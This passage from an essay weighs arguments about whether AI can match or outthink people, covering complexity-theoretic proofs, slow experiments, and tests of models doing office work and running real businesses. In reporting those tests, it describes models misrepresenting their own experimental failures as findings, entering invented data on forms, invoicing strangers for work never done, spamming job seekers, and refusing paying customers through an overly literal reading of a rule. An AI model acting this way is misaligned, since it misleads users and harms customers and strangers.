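Van Rooij and colleagues use reduction, a standard proof technique. They show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve another problem that computer scientists already know is intractable.

The other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. The solver knows that either some short, fast program always gives the right label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to find out which. This is hard because labels that follow a well-hidden rule can look just like random ones. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

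The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its strings to *M* as "situations" and its labels as "behaviours".
3. *M* returns a program. Test it on new strings from the same source, repeat the whole procedure a number of times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a short program can predict the labels, so the first case is true. If no program does, the second case is almost certainly true.
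5. All of this is fast, so *M* would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. Since that is impossible, *M* cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that every AI system people build in the near future will be a "decoy" that looks human-like but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". They extend the conclusion to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a quick way to make and combine the pieces would be a quick solution to the whole problem.

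### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the mistake is in what amounts to step 2. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their reduction lets *D* be any distribution, including one of strings and labels unrelated to people. A method that learns human behaviour well may fail on such a distribution, in which case it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

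The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves, which rules out most of what a random player might try. In the neighbour example, suppose Ingenia knows that only one of ten facts matters, but not which one. There are then 20 possible rules instead of 10³⁰⁸, since each fact can make the neighbour either go out or stay in. If all situations are equally common, ten random examples are enough to identify the right rule about 98% of the time.

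Researchers call such a built-in expectation about what the answer will look like an inductive bias. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small features in every part of a picture, have a bias that suits photographs. No bias suits every possible distribution, but a learner of human behaviour needs only one that suits human behaviour. A workshop report in Neerlandistiek (2024) describes van Rooij's theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and a useful bias is such an assumption.

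Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out learning to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds when that task replaces "human-like AI", yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. If *D* really is arbitrary, the theorem only establishes that some things are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

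Someone might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But no human observer could either, so failing to predict it is hardly a failure of intelligence. Guerzhoy thinks a successful repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

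### After the first exchange

Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in 2026 in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They wrote that the sun would die before anyone created human-level AI through machine learning. Even a sound version of the theorem could not support this, because intractability describes how the work grows as situations get longer but doesn't give the number of years needed for any particular length. They also conceded that AI may match people on "well-circumscribed tasks", which presumably include chess.

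Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers a narrower version of the proof, in which a fast computation must be able to generate *D*. Human behaviour presumably meets this condition if brains are computers. But the proof then shows only that some such distributions are unlearnable, probably including encrypted messages. Whether human behaviour is also unlearnable remains open.

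He adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, either this was an event of almost unimaginable luck or P = NP, which would mean that many problems experts consider intractable have fast solutions. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one had proved it when he wrote. Children are a better counterexample than evolution, which did not work from samples of human behaviour. They come to behave like the people around them after hearing far fewer words than a language model processes, and any head start from evolution is also an inductive bias.

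The low standard for success creates another difficulty for the theorem's defenders. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even this standard, which is hard to believe for ordinary conversation. There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to arrange 100 letters and spaces, and if English carries about one bit per character, only about 10³⁰ of them are plausible English. A random reply therefore has practically no chance of making sense, while language models routinely give sensible replies. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the resemblance to humans breaks down under rigorous testing. Such tests do find strange errors, but their definition only requires a program to beat chance across situations weighted by how often people meet them, so failures in rare situations hardly count.

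### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to Rapaport's (2023) review, they argue that the nervous system, including the brain, is a complex system, which nobody can model or emulate perfectly. In such a system, many parts keep influencing one another, so small differences can lead to very different results. They hold that engineers cannot build artificial general intelligence without a perfect model.

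Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that human-like AI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, not that no other kind of theory could succeed. More importantly, he argues that a perfect model may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. Nobody can perfectly model the atmosphere, which is also a complex system, yet a computer forecast for tomorrow is usually better than the guess of someone looking at the sky. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that intelligence is different, so that an imperfect model of the brain, or a machine that doesn't model the brain at all, would be of little use.

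*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 constraints, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, rather than relying on one missing ingredient. A constraint belongs on the list only if every general intelligence, not just humans, must satisfy it. That is the right condition, but it is hard to check because, as Bakshi acknowledges, people are the only known example of general intelligence.

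### Copying people and doing better than people

Even if Guerzhoy is wrong and the theorem holds for human behaviour, it would not follow that AI cannot outthink people. AI-by-Learning counts a response as correct if it is in *B(s)*, the set of things a person might do. To outthink people, a machine needs good responses, which can differ greatly from what a person might do. For example, people who multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads usually get the answer wrong. A faithful copy of them would too, and a calculator would fail as a copy because it is always right.

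The same is true of harder tasks. AlphaZero's moves are too strange for it to imitate a human chess player well, and a system that could only repeat what mathematicians had already done would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Claude also had a source of information that Ingenia's examples lack, because Lean can check a step even if no person would have thought of it.

A similar theorem about good responses would not help much either. Finding the best plan or the shortest proof can also be intractable, but if brains are computers, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, people face the same limit. An argument that machines cannot outthink people needs an obstacle that stops machines but not brains. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed one. As Guerzhoy describes it, Penrose draws on Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof to argue that human thought may go beyond anything an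 ordinary computer can compute. Van Rooij and colleagues can't accept this proposal without giving up their assumption that human thinking is the kind of computation their theorem describes.

Their warning is stronger when the task is to copy people. Some psychologists have proposed using language models in place of human participants in experiments. A model that avoids a common human mistake would then give the wrong result. Negotiators and teachers also have to predict what people will do, but they don't need a perfect copy of anyone. A machine could do better than them at this part of their work by predicting people slightly more accurately than they do.

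## Laboratories and businesses: where thinking has to wait for experience

Better thinking only helps someone who has the relevant facts, and many important facts have not been recorded anywhere. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone whether a new drug will damage the liver or whether strangers will pay for a new service. Somebody has to give people the drug or offer the service and see what happens. If most practical problems depend on facts like these, a machine could think far better than people and gain little from it.

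### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem. On his blog The Technium, he responded to people who expected a superintelligent machine to transform the world almost at once. He wrote that no intelligence could discover how the human body works just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, or turn the records of past nuclear experiments into a working fusion reactor in a day. It would also have to run experiments, build prototypes and fail, which can happen only as fast as the physical processes involved allow. Kelly still expected AI to speed up discovery. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a restatement on the same blog, lists data, experience and creativity as things besides intelligence that solve problems. Creativity seems out of place on that list because having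 a new idea is a kind of thinking, while data and experience are not.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a similar argument about the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into three stages. Invention produces a capability, such as a language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion happens as people adopt the product and adapt to it. A model's test results are a poor guide to whether the product is useful, so people have to find out by using it.

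Narayanan and Kapoor also think that in some fields extra intelligence is worth little, however long anyone waits. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always predicting heads is right 60% of the time, and greater intelligence can't improve on that with the same information. Nobody knows whether the limit on performance in forecasting elections is far above the best humans, as it was in chess. Long practice in a field doesn't prove that experts are near the limit, since strong chess players had missed some of AlphaZero's ideas for centuries.

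*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can choose the next experiment, and this difference matters for Kelly's argument. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, mixing the compounds doesn't change what they do, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, or more than 40 years. Testing a mixture of half the remaining compounds each time, and keeping whichever half must contain the active one, takes only ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Better thinking therefore cuts the wait from decades to ten months, but if each test gives only a yes or a no, and the researcher knows nothing else about the compounds, no strategy can bring the average much below that.

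Old experiments can also contain more information than people have extracted from them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured, and it can now predict the shapes of many other proteins within minutes. Measuring one used to take months or years. AlphaFold needed the earlier measurements to learn from, but its predictions then replaced many later ones.

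### More ideas than anyone can test

AI systems now produce scientific hypotheses very quickly. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two such systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Both did within hours what would take a research team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, but doctors still have to find out whether it helps patients.

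Reading and writing faster does not make cells grow or patients recover sooner. If ideas become easier to produce while tests take as long as before, testing and checking become the bottleneck, and untested ideas pile up.

A longer backlog of untested ideas can still be a good sign. Suppose a scientist who had ten ideas and time to test five now has 40 ideas and time to test six. The backlog has grown from five to 34, but the six tested ideas may be much better than the old five if the scientist or the AI can tell which ideas are promising. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats how to validate large numbers of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Kapoor and Narayanan warn in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that science as a whole may not benefit even if individual scientists do. For example, if everybody writes twice as many papers of the same quality,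 reviewers have twice as much to read.

The wait is longest in medicine. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and went from a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, by early 2021. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and too short to establish that the drug is safe and keeps working. Establishing that requires a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, which commonly lasts several years.

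Kelly's argument fits drug development closely. If a team spends two years finding a drug and eight years testing it, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster shortens the total from ten years to just over eight.

But human experts have to wait for the same trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so 100 trials yield about ten drugs. A machine whose candidates succeeded one time in five would get 20 drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took just as long. Slow experiments therefore limit how far ahead of people a machine can get, but they don't determine which is ahead. People keep the lead only if, by doing the work, they learn something that a machine cannot learn from their reports.

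### An office tries to automate itself

Office work is a better place to look for such an advantage, because feedback comes sooner and most of the work happens on a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean that it could safely automate the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

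Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. However, Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

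A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, and again none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

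The scores don't measure the share of the job that AI can do, because a model may get 82% by meeting all the easy requirements and none of the hard ones. The human standard is also demanding, since Epoch's employees have done such tasks many times, with feedback from colleagues. A talented newcomer might fail some of these tasks too.

The Remote Labor Index gives a broader comparison, using 240 freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and web apps. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% within eight months. AI judges scored the work far too high. Their score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high, partly because an expert has to open a file in the right software to notice that a beautiful picture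 of a building doesn't match its 3D model.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Running a business is harder still, because customers don't say in advance what they will buy. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* shows how much a model can do before it needs to know that. The blog's author told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and waterworks local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues, and added prices and a marketing plan. All of this drew on existing records, but the model can't learn from them whether equipment sellers will pay for the newsletter.

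Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run shops and other businesses, tried the whole process with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models came up with their own business ideas and competed to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Each model started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000, a bank account and a web browser for each. The businesses could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 lost money:

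| Model | Sales | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18 (Exhibit Volume) | $254 (Gathered Portrait) | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95 (Tacky & Bright) | $503 (Same Day Funeral Programs) | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130 (Pine & Crew) | $311 (DayRun Print) | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent almost nothing. It applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers and a Santa actor who was available in time. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Only Fable sold steadily, mostly funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, but it spent too much on advertising. The losses don't include the cost of running the models.

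About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. That would have cut its total loss from $1,013 to about $70, if filling the extra orders had cost nothing. The loss was therefore small, and most of it came from failing to persuade strangers to buy. The 4% figure presumably includes shops with regular customers and good reviews, and few new firms make a profit in their first three days, so a fair comparison would need human founders working under the same rules. Andon Labs concluded that the models were getting close.

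An earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went much worse. Seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, mostly for computing. One invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them, and a third put itself to sleep for over 40 hours.

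There is some evidence that an AI model's early losses in business need not last. An AI shopkeeper at Anthropic's office lost money in its first phase. Anthropic then gave it better tools, including one that let it collect payment before it ordered goods, and a second AI as its manager. After a year, Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think people could do much better at running the vending machine. Petersson is not a neutral judge, because his company runs such businesses, and a vending machine is about the simplest shop there is. The shopkeeper also needed people to notice what was going wrong and build the tools.

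### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi offered one explanation for why practice might teach what reading cannot. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge *tacit*. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance by turning towards the side they are falling to, more sharply the slower they ride. Hardly any could state this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Tacit knowledge matters in laboratories too. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

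On this explanation, the models failed at Epoch because nobody has written down what makes a chart feel cluttered or a research question worth asking. But neural networks can learn without a stated rule, so they may instead lack the right examples. The internet is full of finished charts, but most rejected drafts, and editors' reasons for rejecting them, are never published.

Several of the failures need a different explanation. Any textbook on experiments warns against mistaking a fault in the set-up for a result, so GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the output limit can't be due to a lack of unwritten knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, blames poor judgement. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but has trouble working out what the user wanted. If that is right,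 the fault lies partly in what training rewards. The model's refusal of the Santa actor fits this account, because the model followed the wording of a rule and missed its purpose.

Keeping track of scattered information is a third difficulty. The benchmark AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model in June 2026, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Better memory might solve much of this, as it did with the ARC-AGI-3 games.

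One way to distinguish these explanations is to give a model the missing knowledge in writing and see whether it improves. Epoch AI did this with Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which players build a deck and explore a wilderness. Models normally had to learn from their own notes on earlier games. They experimented little, and every model used a single deck type, out of 32 broad types, in at least half of its practice games. The models still struggled when the researchers gave them a detailed strategy guide, so missing facts and bad notes were not the whole problem. Tacit knowledge could explain this, because a written guide can't contain everything a good player knows, but poor judgement would explain it equally well. A person who had tried only a few decks would also have little experience to learn from.

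### The era of experience

If models lack experience, developers could let them gather it. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI has learned most of what human records can teach it in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and that no record contains a discovery that nobody has made. Future systems should therefore learn mainly from what happens when they act. Silver and Sutton want four changes:

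- A system should live through one long stream of experience, where today's chatbots mostly handle short, separate conversations. A health assistant, for instance, could follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice.
- It should act on the world directly, through computers, instruments and sensors, as well as talk to people.
- Its rewards should come from consequences. A person who rates a cake recipe by reading it gives only an opinion, while a person who eats the cake reports a result.
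- It should plan with a world model that it keeps correcting, and be free to reason in ways people don't.

The third change matters for outthinking humans because a system that learns to please expert raters can't learn that an idea is good if the raters don't recognise it. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and produced a hundred million more through its own attempts. But a proof checker returns a result almost at once, while it takes longer to see how customers or lungs respond.

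By late 2026, most of this learning still took place before release, and everyday use left most AI systems unchanged. Newer models get better at unfamiliar work. Mantell and Stewart mention that within six months the best models went from struggling with the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, but this improvement came from one model to the next, rather than from a single model learning on the job. A partial exception is the code editor Cursor. In 2025 its maker described how, several times a day, it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Cursor gets this feedback within seconds, hundreds of millions of times a day, and a rejected suggestion does no harm.

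When X is experience, step 2 of the general argument is partly true of present systems, because most of them learn little from their own work as they do it. Step 3 is also more plausible here than in chess or mathematics, because finding an unrecorded fact requires going to look. But a person does not have to do the looking, and even when people do, an AI system can read the results of a trial that doctors ran, and a company can train its next model on the records of a thousand failed shops.

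Silver and Sutton accept that this takes time. They give new drugs as an example, and think that slow trials may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Running many copies at once helps with only some kinds of experience. Ten thousand copies that each ran a shop for one day would together collect more than 27 years of trading days. They could compare prices and advertisements far better than one shopkeeper, but they would still have to wait until next winter to find out which customers came back.
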